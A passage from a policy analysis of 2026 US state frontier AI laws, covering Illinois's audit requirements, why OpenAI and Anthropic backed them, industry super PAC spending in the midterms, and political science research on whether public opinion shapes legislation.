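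| Yearly independent audit | 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a company first becomes a large frontier developer, if that is later |
| First yearly report by the state on incidents | By 1 January 2029 |

Illinois requires large frontier developers to summarise their risk assessments from 2027, but does not require the framework under which those assessments are made until 2028. In practice, developers already need a framework under California's law. The Illinois statute sets no deadline for completing an audit, so the first audit reports may not appear until late 2028 or even 2029.

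WTOP also gives the property damage threshold as $1 million, but the statute sets it at $1 billion, and its casualty threshold is also the same as California's. WTOP wrongly reports that New York requires a single audit when a developer first qualifies. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the three states, lists no audit requirement for New York.

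### Ten days of amendments

Edly-Allen filed four amendments between 11 May and the Senate vote on 21 May, and the Senate adopted all of them. The first, the Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), said much less about audits than the final law:

| Subject | Version of 11 May | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| First audits | 2027 | 2028 |
| Auditing standard | "Best practices" | "Generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" |
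| Auditor's qualifications | None | Demonstrated competence and financial independence |
| Limits on the auditor's use of documents | None stated | Developer may restrict copying and note-taking |
| Redactions in the copy officials may request | Only where federal law requires them | Also trade secrets and security-sensitive details |
| Federal rules a developer may follow instead | Equivalent rules on incident reporting | Must also require equivalent audits |
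| Registration and fees | None | Yearly |

CBS News reports that later amendments addressed concerns from Senate Republicans, the Secure AI Project, Anthropic and the emergency management agency, but does not say who asked for which change. Some changes made the audits more credible, while the extra year and wider redactions made them easier on developers. Anthropic could have wanted both, since a company that has to open its most sensitive files to outsiders has good reason to prefer auditors who are competent and discreet.

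The Illinois General Assembly's amendment of 19 May would also have protected companies whose models other people modify, by no longer counting them as the frontier developers of the modified versions. Trade groups had asked California for a similar protection in 2025 without success. The Illinois Senate passed the bill two days after the amendment, without the clause.

### Auditing without agreed standards

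TechNet, one of the trade groups that had negotiated over SB 53, argued against the audits in committee on 20 May. Its representative, Ninia Linero, said private firms would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards, certifications or clear rules. The Senate's executive committee recommended the 19 May amendment by 13 votes to 0 the same day. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, reports that NetChoice, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and the Chamber of Progress also opposed the audits as premature.

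Representative Daniel Didech, the bill's sponsor in the House, replied that small specialist firms and the large international accounting firms could do the work. He addressed the supply of auditors more than the standards they would apply. Frontier AI safety does not yet have anything like the detailed, widely accepted rules on what financial auditors should examine in a company's accounts, so two competent auditors could examine the same developer and reach different conclusions.

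The NYU center thinks the trade groups' argument is weak for two reasons. Auditors have until 2028 to develop their methods, and a legal requirement will encourage them to do so. Auditors also only have to check whether a developer did what it promised, which doesn't require agreement on how safe a model should be.

The second reason holds only if the promises are specific. The center itself quotes "we may also solicit external expert input" as an example of a commitment nobody can audit. An auditor would also have struggled with the ambiguous wording behind the dispute over OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex.

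TechNet is therefore right that auditors will have to make subjective judgements. But much of the subjectivity comes from the developers' own wording. They could make it more precise, but may prefer not to, since a vague promise is harder to break. The center suggests that the emergency management agency publish guidance on what counts as an adequate audit.

Didech may also have been too optimistic about the supply of auditors. Latham & Watkins expects few qualified candidates at first, because financial auditors may not understand AI safety, and safety researchers may lack audit experience or independence from developers. But the law requires one audit per company, and only a handful of companies are large enough to need one. Demand could still grow. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) cites a projection of about 30 models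 above the computing threshold in 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

### Why two developers broke with the trade groups

The NYU center, CBS News and WTOP name only trade groups as opponents of the bill. OpenAI's support is harder to explain than Anthropic's because OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, while Anthropic endorsed it.

One reason, according to OpenAI, is that it wants similar state laws to lead to a national standard. Caitlin Niedermeyer, from the company's global affairs team, told an Illinois Senate committee in April that aligned laws in Illinois, California and New York could "help create a de facto national direction of travel". After the signing, Lehane (2026) called the process "reverse federalism" in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*. On the day of the House vote, OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework, which Crowell & Moring says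 was designed to match the requirements of all three states.

The three states have about a fifth of the US population, but legislators estimate that they account for 40% of its AI market. A company that expects Congress to copy their laws has a reason to help write them. Illinois also lets developers comply with an equivalent federal law instead of its own, so OpenAI could support the bill without committing itself to permanent state regulation.

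This motive better explains support for the rules the three states share than support for audits, which made the Illinois law less like the other two. Yet OpenAI, in an opinion article in the Daily Herald, an Illinois newspaper, praised the audits as even more significant than the disclosure rules. The company may have expected a federal law to require audits anyway. The FRONTIER Act, introduced 17 days after Pritzker signed SB 315, does require them.

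Supporting the bill also cost developers little. Latham & Watkins expects those that already comply with the California and New York laws to need no significant new spending for more than a year. But every large frontier developer has this advantage, because California's law already applies to them all. Low cost can explain why OpenAI and Anthropic did not resist the bill, but not why they actively supported it.

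The two companies might have hoped to burden competitors. An audit that costs the same for everyone weighs more on a company with $600 million in revenue than on one with $60 billion. The audits would also expose rivals that publish ambitious safety frameworks but don't follow them. However, neither company has given this as a reason, and the law exempts developers below the revenue threshold from audits, so it would do little to keep new competitors out.

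Concern about safety is also a plausible motive, especially for Anthropic, which had supported disclosure rules before and sought changes to the audit provisions. OpenAI's record in Illinois is mixed, because it had also supported SB 3444, a bill that would have limited developers' liability for catastrophic harm. Gabriel Weil, a legal scholar, told Fortune (2026) that developers would get "near total protection from liability" in exchange for a very weak requirement. An OpenAI spokesperson said the bill's approach would reduce serious risks while still letting people and businesses use the technology.

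*Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America's Strongest AI Safety Bill* reports that Lehane later called OpenAI's blanket support for SB 3444 an oversight and said the company had never supported the liability shield. If that is true, the episode is weaker evidence of OpenAI's motives. If not, it suggests that the company cared more about predictable rules than strict ones.

There is hardly any direct evidence that public pressure moved either company. Neither mentioned polls in its statements on SB 315, and the bill passed so quickly that most Illinois voters probably heard little about it. The sponsors did appeal to familiar fears. Didech cited what he called the first AI-inspired mass shooting and an AI-assisted attack on a water utility. But the law defines catastrophic risk the same way California's does, and that definition would not cover a shooting by someone a chatbot had inspired.

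OpenAI probably supported the bill mainly because it wants a national standard, and the low cost made that easy. Internal emails or drafts showing what the company asked legislators to change would be better evidence than its public statements. The trade groups speak for many companies, some of which may fear that legislators will extend compulsory audits to other kinds of AI. The groups also had less to gain from good relations with the sponsors of a bill that two of the main regulated companies already supported.

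The split within the industry weakened its case against the audits. A legislator who heard from TechNet that the audits were unworkable could answer that two of the companies facing them had agreed to them. OpenAI had not backed the audits in SB 53, and they were dropped from the bill. The developers' support may not be what saved the audits in Illinois, though, because concern about frontier AI had also grown since 2025.

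### A poll paid for by Anthropic

In Massachusetts, the AI developer Anthropic used polling to promote regulation. It sponsored a survey that the MassINC Polling Group released on the Monday before a state Senate debate scheduled for 23 July 2026. GBH, a public broadcaster in Boston, reported that 75% of the state's voters strongly or somewhat supported the proposed AI regulation.

The proposal, part of a larger economic development bill, would have required major AI developers to write safety frameworks. It would also have set up a commission to consider further questions, such as whether outside auditors should verify that developers follow their safety protocols. Massachusetts senators were debating a less definite commitment to audits than Illinois had just made.

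GBH does not give the sample size, the interview dates or the wording of the main question. It also does not say how many of the 75% supported the bill strongly, or whether respondents heard any argument against it. The result is at least plausible, since it is close to the results of national polls on similar proposals.

MassINC also tested nine specific measures, including incident reports within 24 hours, whistleblower protection, yearly updates to safety plans and penalties of up to $1 million. Support for them averaged 56%, 19 points lower than for the proposal as a whole. Some measures must have scored below that average. If four had 70% support, for instance, the other five would have averaged about 45%. The lower average may instead reflect how MassINC asked about the measures, such as by having respondents choose from a list.

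If the gap is real, voters like the idea of AI regulation more than many of the duties it would impose. Legislators and lobbyists bargain over those duties. A senator could cite the 75% to justify passing the bill and the 56% to justify removing some of its provisions.

The poll also found that 82% thought AI could create "serious risks" without safeguards. GBH's account of the question includes examples such as chemical weapons and large cyberattacks, which would alarm most people even if they had not worried about AI before. A majority wanted Massachusetts to lead on safety standards rather than wait for other states or the federal government.

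Anthropic had an interest in the result because it was pressing states to act. Beauclarine Thomas, who handles the company's state and local government relations, told GBH that the real choice was between state action and no action. GBH's report quotes nobody who opposed the bill.

Unlike the Carnegie survey in California, this poll appeared in time to influence a vote. Researchers could test whether it did by comparing the AI provisions before and after the debate and asking senators whether they had seen the results. They would also have to separate the poll's effect from that of Anthropic's own lobbying.

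### California's SB 813 and AB 1405

California took up outside checks again in September 2026, when Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405, which OpenAI and Anthropic backed. Both bills dated from 2025 and addressed who is qualified to check an AI company, a question Illinois had largely left to developers. As introduced, AB 1405 would have created a state register of AI auditors, and SB 813 would have had the attorney general approve private organisations that could certify AI models as meeting safety standards.

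State approval of auditors would partly address TechNet's complaint that they have no certification. But the original SB 813 also offered developers of certified models a defence in lawsuits over injuries or property damage. That defence is open to the same objection as SB 3444 in Illinois, because a developer could gain protection from liability by passing an undemanding check. Auditors competing for developers' business would also have a reason to keep their standards low, unless the state withdrew approval from those that did.

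## The 2026 elections: candidates, super PACs and voters

Three authors of state AI laws ran for the US House of Representatives in 2026. Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado won their seats in November, but Alex Bores of New York lost a Democratic primary in June. Two networks of super PACs, both funded largely from within the AI industry, took opposite sides on regulation and together spent about $117 million. There is little evidence that voters rewarded or punished anyone for a frontier transparency law. The best-documented ads against Bores were about immigration, and the exit-poll questions reported by news outlets were about AI and data centers in general.

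### Two networks from one industry

Leading the Future began in August 2025. It wants a single, light national framework for AI regulation instead of differing state laws. Its main donors are the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Brockman's wife, Anna. It says it raised $125 million in 2025, according to HR NEWS (2026), a newsletter that summarises reporting by The Intercept and others. One affiliate, Think Big, spends on Democrats, and another, American Mission, spends on Republicans. A nonprofit arm can run issue advertisements without naming its donors.

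Two former members of Congress, the Republican Chris Stewart and the Democrat Brad Carson, founded Public First a few months later to oppose it. Carson also heads Americans for Responsible Innovation. The network favours transparency requirements for frontier developers and opposes federal preemption of state laws. Scripps News (2026) reports that the network's nonprofit arm, Public First Action, had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic.

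It is unclear how much of Anthropic's money reached election campaigns. According to HR NEWS, the company gave on condition that the nonprofit not use the money for elections. Such a condition has limited effect, because the donation can pay for the group's other work and leave more of its remaining funds for candidates. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, personally gave $1 million.

The spending and results below come from a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV Profit (2026), an Indian business news site. Public First supplied its own spending figure.

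| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates for Congress it backed | 48 | 17 |
| Winners | 41, with two races still undecided | 10 |
| Win rate | 85% | 59% |

These are large sums for single-issue groups, but others spent far more. Elon Musk put more than $445 million into the elections, and Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, spent $166 million.

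### Why a high win rate proves little

A network can raise its win rate by backing candidates who would win anyway. Suppose it backs 40 candidates who each have a 97% chance of winning and eight who each have a 50% chance. On average, about 43 of the 48 will win, a rate of 89%, even if its money has no effect. Leading the Future's 41 winners are consistent with that.

Much of the network's spending before the November vote went to safe seats. The Intercept analyzed federal records and found, according to HR NEWS, that the network had spent $7.4 million on general-election races by late October, with only 31% of it, about $2.3 million, going to competitive ones.

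Most of Leading the Future's candidates in competitive races lost, according to a WIRED report cited in the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*. The most expensive defeat was Senator Darline Graham's. Graham, a South Carolina Republican, got 46.5% of the vote in a state that President Trump had won by 18 points two years earlier. The super PAC Building the Future spent $4.8 million supporting her through two campaign arms. *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, Politico, 2026) describes Building the Future as closely linked to Leading the Future.

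These defeats are no better evidence than the victories. Graham and two other losing candidates the network backed, Laurie Buckhout in North Carolina and Aaron Flint in Montana, were Republicans in a year when Democrats won in places they had not won for decades. In April, Fox News' *AI-backed super PAC expands into multiple GOP primaries after claiming early wins* had described Flint's district as reliably Republican. Public First's lower win rate has a similar explanation. It lost several races with Republican candidates and did better with Democrats, according to UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham*, which summarises a TechCrunch report.

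Leading the Future took its strategy from Fairshake, which backed the winner in 52 of 61 races in 2024. That is also an 85% win rate, but its winners included three in Senate battlegrounds and nine in House battlegrounds, where money is more likely to have mattered. A useful measure would compare a network's wins with the number that independent race ratings predicted before it began to spend.

Most of what the two networks spent directly on races went to primaries. By The Intercept's count, they had spent $50.7 million on primaries by late October, compared with about $8.5 million on the general election. Spending in safe seats can still affect who goes to Congress, because the primary decides the winner in a district that one party always wins. Leading the Future told TechCrunch that money has more effect in primaries, where it can make a candidate known and influence the candidate's approach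 to AI. It claimed early victories in Texas, North Carolina and Illinois. But it also supported candidates who already had Trump's endorsement, so some of those primaries may have been nearly as safe as the general election.

A winning candidate may not vote as the donors hope, either. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who won the governorship of Florida. Donalds then publicly supported state AI regulations that the group's funders opposed. Representative Ben McAdams of Utah, one of the candidates the group helped most, called for "federal guardrails" after his victory.

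### Meta's money for state elections

Meta planned to spend on state rather than congressional races, and state legislators wrote the transparency laws at issue. The Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026) reported in February that Meta had announced $20 million for its California super PAC and $45 million for another committee, the American Technology Excellence Project. The $65 million total is more than Leading the Future reported spending.

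Meta's committees may not have spent the budgets announced for them, and there is no good public account of what they achieved. NDTV Profit and Miller and colleagues reviewed the AI industry's election results in November but do not mention the committees. The committees did not stop California from passing SB 53 in 2025 or two more AI bills in 2026. State campaign finance records would show which candidates they backed, and roll calls in the 2027 sessions would show whether those who won voted against AI bills more often than similar colleagues.

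### Alex Bores's defeat in Manhattan

Bores, the sponsor of the RAISE Act, ran in New York's 12th congressional district, where Representative Jerry Nadler was retiring. Leading the Future made him its first target and spent about $8 million against him through Think Big. Public First, the opposing AI network, spent more to support him, either $15 million according to NDTV Profit or $13.2 million according to totals from federal records cited by HR NEWS.

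He lost on 23 June. With 85% of the vote counted, his Assembly colleague Micah Lasher had 39.1%, Bores 35% and Jack Schlossberg 11%.

Think Big's early advertising focused on Bores's former job at Palantir and did not attack the RAISE Act. Palantir is a data company that works for Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the federal agency carrying out Trump's deportations. By February, Think Big had spent $1.1 million on these television advertisements and messages, one of which read "Reject Bores' hypocrisy on ICE." Bores replied that he had left Palantir because of its work for ICE, and pointed out that one of its founders, Joe Lonsdale, was a donor to Leading the Future.

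Fairshake had also campaigned on whatever issues moved voters instead of on its own industry. The Manhattan advertisements focused on Bores's past employer, which suggests that the network's strategists did not think Democrats would turn against him for regulating AI. Any voters who abandoned him because of these advertisements were objecting to that employer rather than to his law.

The advertisements may still have decided the race, since Lasher led by 4.1 points and moving just over 2% of voters from Bores to Lasher would have been enough to account for that lead. But other influences could easily have had as large an effect. A super PAC backed by former mayor Michael Bloomberg spent $10 million promoting Lasher. Bloomberg, Nadler and Governor Hochul all endorsed him, and a retiring representative's support counts for a lot in a party primary.

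Some observers thought the attacks had helped Bores by letting him run as an enemy of the AI industry. He said in February that they had been "nothing but a benefit so far", though any candidate under attack would want donors to believe that. To find out whether the attacks helped or hurt him, a pollster would have had to question the same primary voters before and after they saw the advertisements.

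The victory cost Leading the Future further donations. Brockman had promised it another $25 million but withdrew the pledge after an outcry among OpenAI's employees. In October the investor Ron Conway, the super PAC's only named Democratic donor, said through a spokesperson that he would not give again.

### The victories of Wiener and Rutinel

Public First supported both Wiener and Rutinel, and transferred $3 million to a committee backing Wiener. Wiener wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, two of the best-known AI bills in the country. His election shows that a politician can write such bills and still advance his career, but it is not evidence that the bills won him votes, because he had represented San Francisco in the state Senate and was well known for other reasons.

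Rutinel's victory in Colorado's 8th district is somewhat better evidence because, as Miller and colleagues report, he made his work on state AI laws central to his campaign. But the law he helped write, Colorado's since-replaced AI Act, was not about frontier models, so voters who liked his record were not necessarily endorsing safety frameworks or incident reports. Like Wiener, he was a Democrat running in an excellent year for Democrats.

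Including Doug Fiefia, who won his state Senate primary in Utah, three of the four authors succeeded. Four cases are too few to establish a pattern, and nobody has compared these candidates with similar ones who had no record on AI. The New York Assembly offers a better test. By Longterm Wiki's count, 22 members voted against the RAISE Act in 2025, and researchers could compare their 2026 results with those of supporters from the same party in similar districts.

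### What the exit polls asked

The polling firm SSRS surveyed voters for a consortium that included the Associated Press and the major television networks, according to Reuters in The Standard's *Top takeaways from the US midterm elections*. All the national networks also relied on one voter poll in the 2025 elections, according to SSRS (2025). Similar figures from NBC and CBS therefore do not independently confirm each other.

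Two-thirds of voters in the NBC exit poll said AI would do society more harm than good, according to NDTV Profit. In another widely quoted result, 56% of voters called AI and data centers a "crucial" or "major" factor in their vote for Congress. Nazzaro and Frazin's *Voters fiercely reject data centers* reports that 23% said crucial and 33% said major.

News outlets describe the subject of the second question differently, though they are probably all paraphrasing the same question. The Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections* uses "AI and data centers", Nazzaro and Frazin use only "data centers", and CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) uses "AI data centers". With any of these wordings, someone opposed to a nearby data center could answer "crucial" without having thought about AI safety.

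Voters could also call any number of factors important. More than half said government corruption was crucial (Boak, Yoo and Lodhi, *How Trump and Republicans lost the 2026 midterm elections*, Associated Press, 2026). The table compares these answers.

| Factor in the vote for Congress | "Crucial" | "Crucial" or "major" | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI and data centers | 23% | 56% | Nazzaro and Frazin |
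| Government corruption | More than half | About nine in ten | Boak and colleagues; CBS News (2026) |
| Cost of living | Slightly less than corruption | Nearly nine in ten | Boak and colleagues; The Standard |

If 90% of voters named the cost of living as important and 56% named AI and data centers, at least 46% named both. That is at least four in five of the voters who named AI and data centers. For many of them, AI may have been one more reason to vote as they already intended.

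When pollsters asked voters for their single most important issue, very few named AI, as in polls before the election. Mills (2026) reports in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* that Brent Buchanan, who heads the Republican polling firm Cygnal, said after the election that AI came last among the factors driving the vote, at 1%. *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026), from the libertarian Cato Institute, adds that AI ranked last among the factors in several of NBC's exit polls. Cato opposes most AI regulation and could be expected to stress such results, but Buchanan's finding agrees with them.

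Cygnal also asked which industries Democrats should crack down on after their victory. Respondents put AI companies and data centers alongside health insurers and drug companies. Because a crackdown was built into the question, the answers identify unpopular industries better than they measure demand for new laws.

### Data centers, jobs and electricity bills

Opposition to data centers was the clearest AI-related result of the election. In the NBC exit poll, 76% said they would oppose a new data center in their community. Voters also decided 41 local ballot contests about data centers, 21 of them in Ohio, and sided against the industry in all but one. Mills reports that they approved 27 measures against data centers and rejected 13 that would have helped builders. Other outlets' counts differ slightly.

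A national survey from August 2026 helps to explain this opposition. Its authors, writing in Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026), had asked 1,000 adults to give their reasons in their own words:

- 28% mentioned harm to the environment, such as the use of scarce water;
- 15% mentioned their quality of life, including noise;
- 13% expressed a broad distrust of AI and the companies behind it;
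- 10% mentioned higher utility bills.

Only distrust of AI has much to do with frontier transparency laws, since a law that makes OpenAI publish a safety framework would do nothing about noise, water or electricity prices. One respondent who distrusted AI wanted it "better regulated" and "proven safe" before companies deployed it on a large scale, which comes close to the case for SB 1047.

Fear of job losses is a separate issue. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns in Michigan and Texas, heard young union members worry that AI would eliminate the careers they were training for. He admitted that politicians do not yet have a strong answer, and frontier transparency laws do not provide one.

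The winning Democrats mostly campaigned on such everyday concerns. Gina Hinojosa, who won the governorship of Texas, promised a moratorium on new data centers. Annie Andrews, who defeated Graham in South Carolina, offered protections for children online and phone-free schools. Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia mentioned human extinction in his victory speech, but he did so to attack technology billionaires who warn of it while building their own bunkers.

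These concerns could still help the sponsors of transparency laws. A legislator who wants to appear tough on AI companies may support any bill the companies dislike, including one on safety frameworks. But that legislator could equally vote for a moratorium on data centers, tell voters that the problem has been dealt with, and let the frontier bill die in committee.

### The Democratic wave as a rival explanation

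Democrats would probably have done well in 2026 even if AI had not been an issue. The president's party usually loses seats in midterm elections, as The Straits Times' *US midterms* points out. Trump's approval was 38% in early exit polls, and about two-thirds of voters thought his policies had made the economy worse. Adam Kovacevich, the head of the trade group Chamber of Progress, called attempts to present the vote as an AI or data center election "wish-casting". His group lobbies against AI bills and benefits from his interpretation, but the polling on inflation and corruption supports it.

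CBS News, by contrast, says that opposition to data centers "benefited Democratic candidates", since most opponents voted for them. This is weak evidence because 76% of voters oppose data centers, so the opponents are much like the whole electorate, which would have leaned Democratic that year anyway. CBS News also found that most Republicans opposed having a data center nearby but still voted predominantly Republican.

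The August survey goes further by controlling for party, ideology and demographics. Opponents of data centers were still more likely to plan to vote for Democrats, but the direction of cause is uncertain. Trump had championed data centers, so people who turned against him over inflation or the war with Iran may have turned against data centers as well. Controlling for party does not rule this out, because Republicans disappointed in Trump could still call themselves Republicans.

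Two governors' races show how much party mattered. Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, and Josh Shapiro, the Democratic governor of Pennsylvania, both became more sceptical of data centers as the election approached, but Shapiro won and Abbott lost. The simplest explanation is that Abbott was a Republican, though voters may have doubted his sincerity because he had once promised to make Texas the centre of AI development.

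A better test would compare how far the vote shifted towards Democrats in places with and without planned data centers, controlling for income, past voting and local electricity prices. Even a clear difference would be evidence about data centers, not about disclosure by developers.

### How the two networks explained the results

Carson called the elections "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", although seven of Public First's 17 candidates had lost, and predicted that AI safety would be a litmus test for candidates in 2028. He based his view partly on Graham's defeat, which he took as proof that "being pro-data center can't help you". Being a Republican in 2026 may explain the defeat equally well.

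Leading the Future also claimed success, and said it would keep spending in the 2028 campaign. Its spokesman, Jesse Hunt, said that "AI regulation cannot pass without 60 votes in the Senate" and that anyone serious about passing it needed a broad coalition. A minority of senators can indeed block a federal bill, so the network can protect the industry from new federal rules without winning most races. But it also wants Congress to override state laws, which would take 60 votes too. If Congress passes nothing, the laws in California, New York and Illinois remain in force.

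### Whether the threat of spending deters legislators

Super PACs can influence politicians without changing any election result. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigned for the RAISE Act, says Leading the Future set out to "intimidate" lawmakers into not "sticking their necks out" on AI safety. Doug Calidas of Americans for Responsible Innovation said in February that members of both parties were "scared" of another Fairshake.

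The argument makes sense because few people choose a candidate based on frontier AI policy. Suppose that sponsoring a transparency bill gains a legislator 0.2 points in the next election, but also brings a one in ten chance of an opposing advertising campaign that would lose them 4 points. The expected loss is 0.4 points, twice the gain. A cautious legislator would leave the bill to someone else, even though most constituents support it and an attack is unlikely. One expensive campaign against a single legislator could deter hundreds of others in this way.

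Direct evidence that super PACs have scared politicians away from frontier AI bills is scarce. Haworth and Calidas both campaign for regulation and have reason to portray the industry as intimidating. The anonymous claim that an advertisement against Bores "scared" Hochul into weakening the RAISE Act has little support. No legislator appears to have said publicly that they dropped a frontier AI bill for fear of a super PAC, although few would admit it.

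State lawmaking did continue. Illinois passed SB 315 in May 2026 with no votes against it in the House, while Think Big was attacking Bores. Newsom signed two more AI bills in September, three months after Bores lost. But OpenAI and Anthropic supported all three bills, so legislators could reasonably expect that a network funded by OpenAI's president would not target them. A proper test of deterrence would require bills that the whole industry opposed.

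The threat probably became less frightening in 2026. Bores received at least $13 million from Public First, so the next target can hope for similar help, which the crypto industry's critics did not have in 2024. Fairshake's record also looks worse. It spent $40 million in 2024 to help remove Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio, and the crypto industry spent another $64 million in 2026 trying to stop his return, but Brown won. Alex Jacquez of the Groundwork Collective, a progressive advocacy group, now expects members of Congress to be "much more frightened of being on the wrong side of voters" than of the industry's money. His prediction is more plausible for data centers, an issue on which voters have shown they will act, than for safety frameworks.

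Deterrence would have its greatest effect by keeping bills from being introduced, which leaves no public record. Researchers could ask legislative staff in confidence which proposals they had abandoned and why. They could also study state legislators who plan to run for Congress, where Leading the Future has spent most of its money. If the threat of that spending deters them, these legislators should have sponsored fewer frontier AI bills since August 2025 than colleagues with similar views who don't plan to run.

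## Evidence from political science on whether opinion moves lawmakers

Each frontier AI bill passed or failed only once, so nobody can observe what the same legislature would have done if public opinion had been different or there had been fewer lobbyists. Political scientists instead compare public opinion with policy across hundreds of decisions on other subjects, or give opinion data to randomly selected legislators and see whether they act differently. In the comparisons, state governments respond to opinion but adopt what the majority wants only about half the time.

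### How often state policy matches the majority

*The Democratic Deficit in the States* (Lax and Phillips, 2012) compared public opinion with state policy on 39 questions in eight areas, including abortion, law enforcement, health care and education. Pollsters rarely survey every state on such questions, so Lax and Phillips estimated state opinion from national surveys. They estimated how answers varied by location and by characteristics such as age and education, then adjusted the results to match the makeup of each state's population.

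They measured two things that are easy to confuse. Congruence is how often a policy matches the majority's view. Responsiveness is how much more likely a policy becomes as support for it grows. The economist Matsusaka (2026) describes the responsiveness of legislators as the coefficient β in an equation of this form:

vote = α + β × (support among constituents) + error

β measures how strongly policy follows opinion, so it would be zero if legislators ignored their constituents. But β can be large even when majorities often don't get the laws they want. Suppose that 55% of people in one state support a law, 65% in a second and 75% in a third, and that only the third state adopts it. Policy follows opinion across the three states, yet two of the three majorities don't get the law.

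Lax and Phillips also found that policy responded strongly to opinion on the specific question, even after they controlled for other influences, but that it matched the majority only half the time. It did so more often on salient issues. Interest groups affected whether policy ended up to the left or right of majority opinion more than they affected how often the two differed.

Other measures are slightly higher. In *Popular Control of Public Policy*, Matsusaka examined ten high-profile issues across the 50 states and found that policy matched the majority 59% of the time, nine points better than tossing a coin. Matsusaka (2024) later studied 4,094 votes by legislators on 32 laws in nine states where citizens can force a referendum on a new law by collecting signatures. Legislators voted with the majority in their district 66% of the time, the same rate they would have reached by following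 the majority in about a third of the votes and tossing a coin in the rest. Laws that citizens petition against are unusually controversial, so legislators had more reason to think about voters than they would with a bill on safety frameworks.

*Democratic deficit on salient issues* confirmed the gap between opinion and policy with newer data, and found that states were more likely to change a policy to match opinion when the majority was larger. That is encouraging for sponsors of AI bills with 75% or 80% support. However, the study covered seven salient issues in health and immigration, whereas voters rank AI near the bottom of their concerns.

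Opinion and policy can also match because politicians have persuaded the public. In *How Do Citizens React When Politicians Support Policies They Oppose*, Broockman and Butler had state legislators write to constituents who disagreed with them. The letters moved those constituents towards the legislator's position, with or without a detailed explanation. People with no settled view of frontier AI may be at least as easy to move, so a match between a law and later polls would be weak evidence that the public had influenced the law.

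### Average citizens, the affluent and organised interests

The best-known study of whose opinions count, *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), concerns federal policy. Gilens and Page collected 1,779 survey questions about proposed policy changes from 1981 to 2002. For each proposal, they estimated support among people with middle incomes and among the affluent (those at the 90th income percentile), recorded where major interest groups stood, and checked whether the government made the change within four years.

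On their own, the preferences of average citizens predicted policy quite well, with a coefficient of 0.64. When Gilens and Page added affluent citizens (0.76) and interest groups (0.56) to the same equation, the coefficient for average citizens fell to 0.03. They concluded that less affluent Americans have essentially no influence over what their government does.

Three replies disputed this. Bashir (2015) argued that the method tends to underestimate the influence of average citizens. Middle-income and affluent people mostly want the same things, and when preferences are so closely correlated, a regression can easily attribute one group's influence to the other. *When Do the Rich Win?*, by Branham, Soroka and Wlezien, looked at outcomes instead and found that majorities of the two income groups agreed on about 90% of the proposals. On the 185 where they disagreed, the affluent got their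 way 53% of the time and the middle 47%. With so few cases, the margin of error is about seven points, so that difference could be due to chance.

Enns argued in *Relative Policy Support and Coincidental Representation* (2015) that middle-income people can be well represented even when their level of support for a policy differs from that of the affluent. Suppose that 80% of the affluent and 70% of middle-income people support one proposal, while 50% and 40% support another. A government that listens only to the affluent will favour the first proposal, which middle-income people also prefer.

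Gilens and Page had already called it a coincidence when average citizens are represented because they agree with the affluent, since they would lose that representation if the affluent changed their minds. This is a fair answer to a question about power, but the reason the two groups agree matters less for predicting whether a popular bill will pass. They probably do agree on AI testing, since the 2025 Maryland survey found large majorities in favor at every level of education.

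The finding on interest groups is more relevant to AI bills, and the three replies leave it mostly intact. Gilens and Page calculated the balance between groups like this:

net alignment = ln(F + 1) − ln(O + 1)

Net alignment is ln(F + 1) − ln(O + 1), where F is the number of groups strongly in favour plus half the number somewhat in favour, and O is the same for groups opposed. If four groups strongly oppose a bill and none supports it, net alignment is ln(1) − ln(5), or about −1.6. If two of the four switch sides, it rises to zero. By this measure, a split within an industry can matter as much as a new coalition of supporters. But the formula counts each group equally, and a legislator may well listen more to a company that the bill would regulate than to a trade group with no members above the threshold.

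### When business loses its advantage

Pepper Culpepper argues in *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011) that business influence depends on how much attention an issue gets. His main cases are the rules on corporate takeovers in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan. Few voters follow such rules, and managers generally got the ones they wanted.

Business has three advantages in what he calls quiet politics. Its lobbyists know the subject better than legislators do, and politicians have little reason to learn it because voters will not reward them for doing so. Much of the decision-making takes place in working groups and other informal settings where business is well represented. Journalists who do not know the subject also tend to repeat the industry's account of it.

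When the public starts paying attention, politicians have a reason to learn the details or find independent experts, and can win votes by opposing business. Culpepper contrasts takeovers with executive pay, which had begun to anger the public. Managers had the same resources and expertise in disputes over pay but much less control over the outcome.

His detailed case studies let him trace who took part in each decision, but they cover only a handful of countries, too few to show how often the argument holds. Takeovers and executive pay also differ in more than salience, since it is easier to object to a chief executive's salary than to a rule on voting rights. Research on trade policy, another technical subject, offers some support. *Does the U.S. Congress Respond to Public Opinion on Trade* presents qualitative evidence that interest groups may be the main reason legislators change position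 on trade.

Culpepper uses "salience" to mean the public's attention to an issue, not the issue's influence on their votes. Researchers often measure that attention by press coverage. A rogue AI agent can be front-page news for a week without changing how anyone votes. Business could still lose influence that week if legislators expected voters to remember the story.

### How politicians and their staff misjudge opinion

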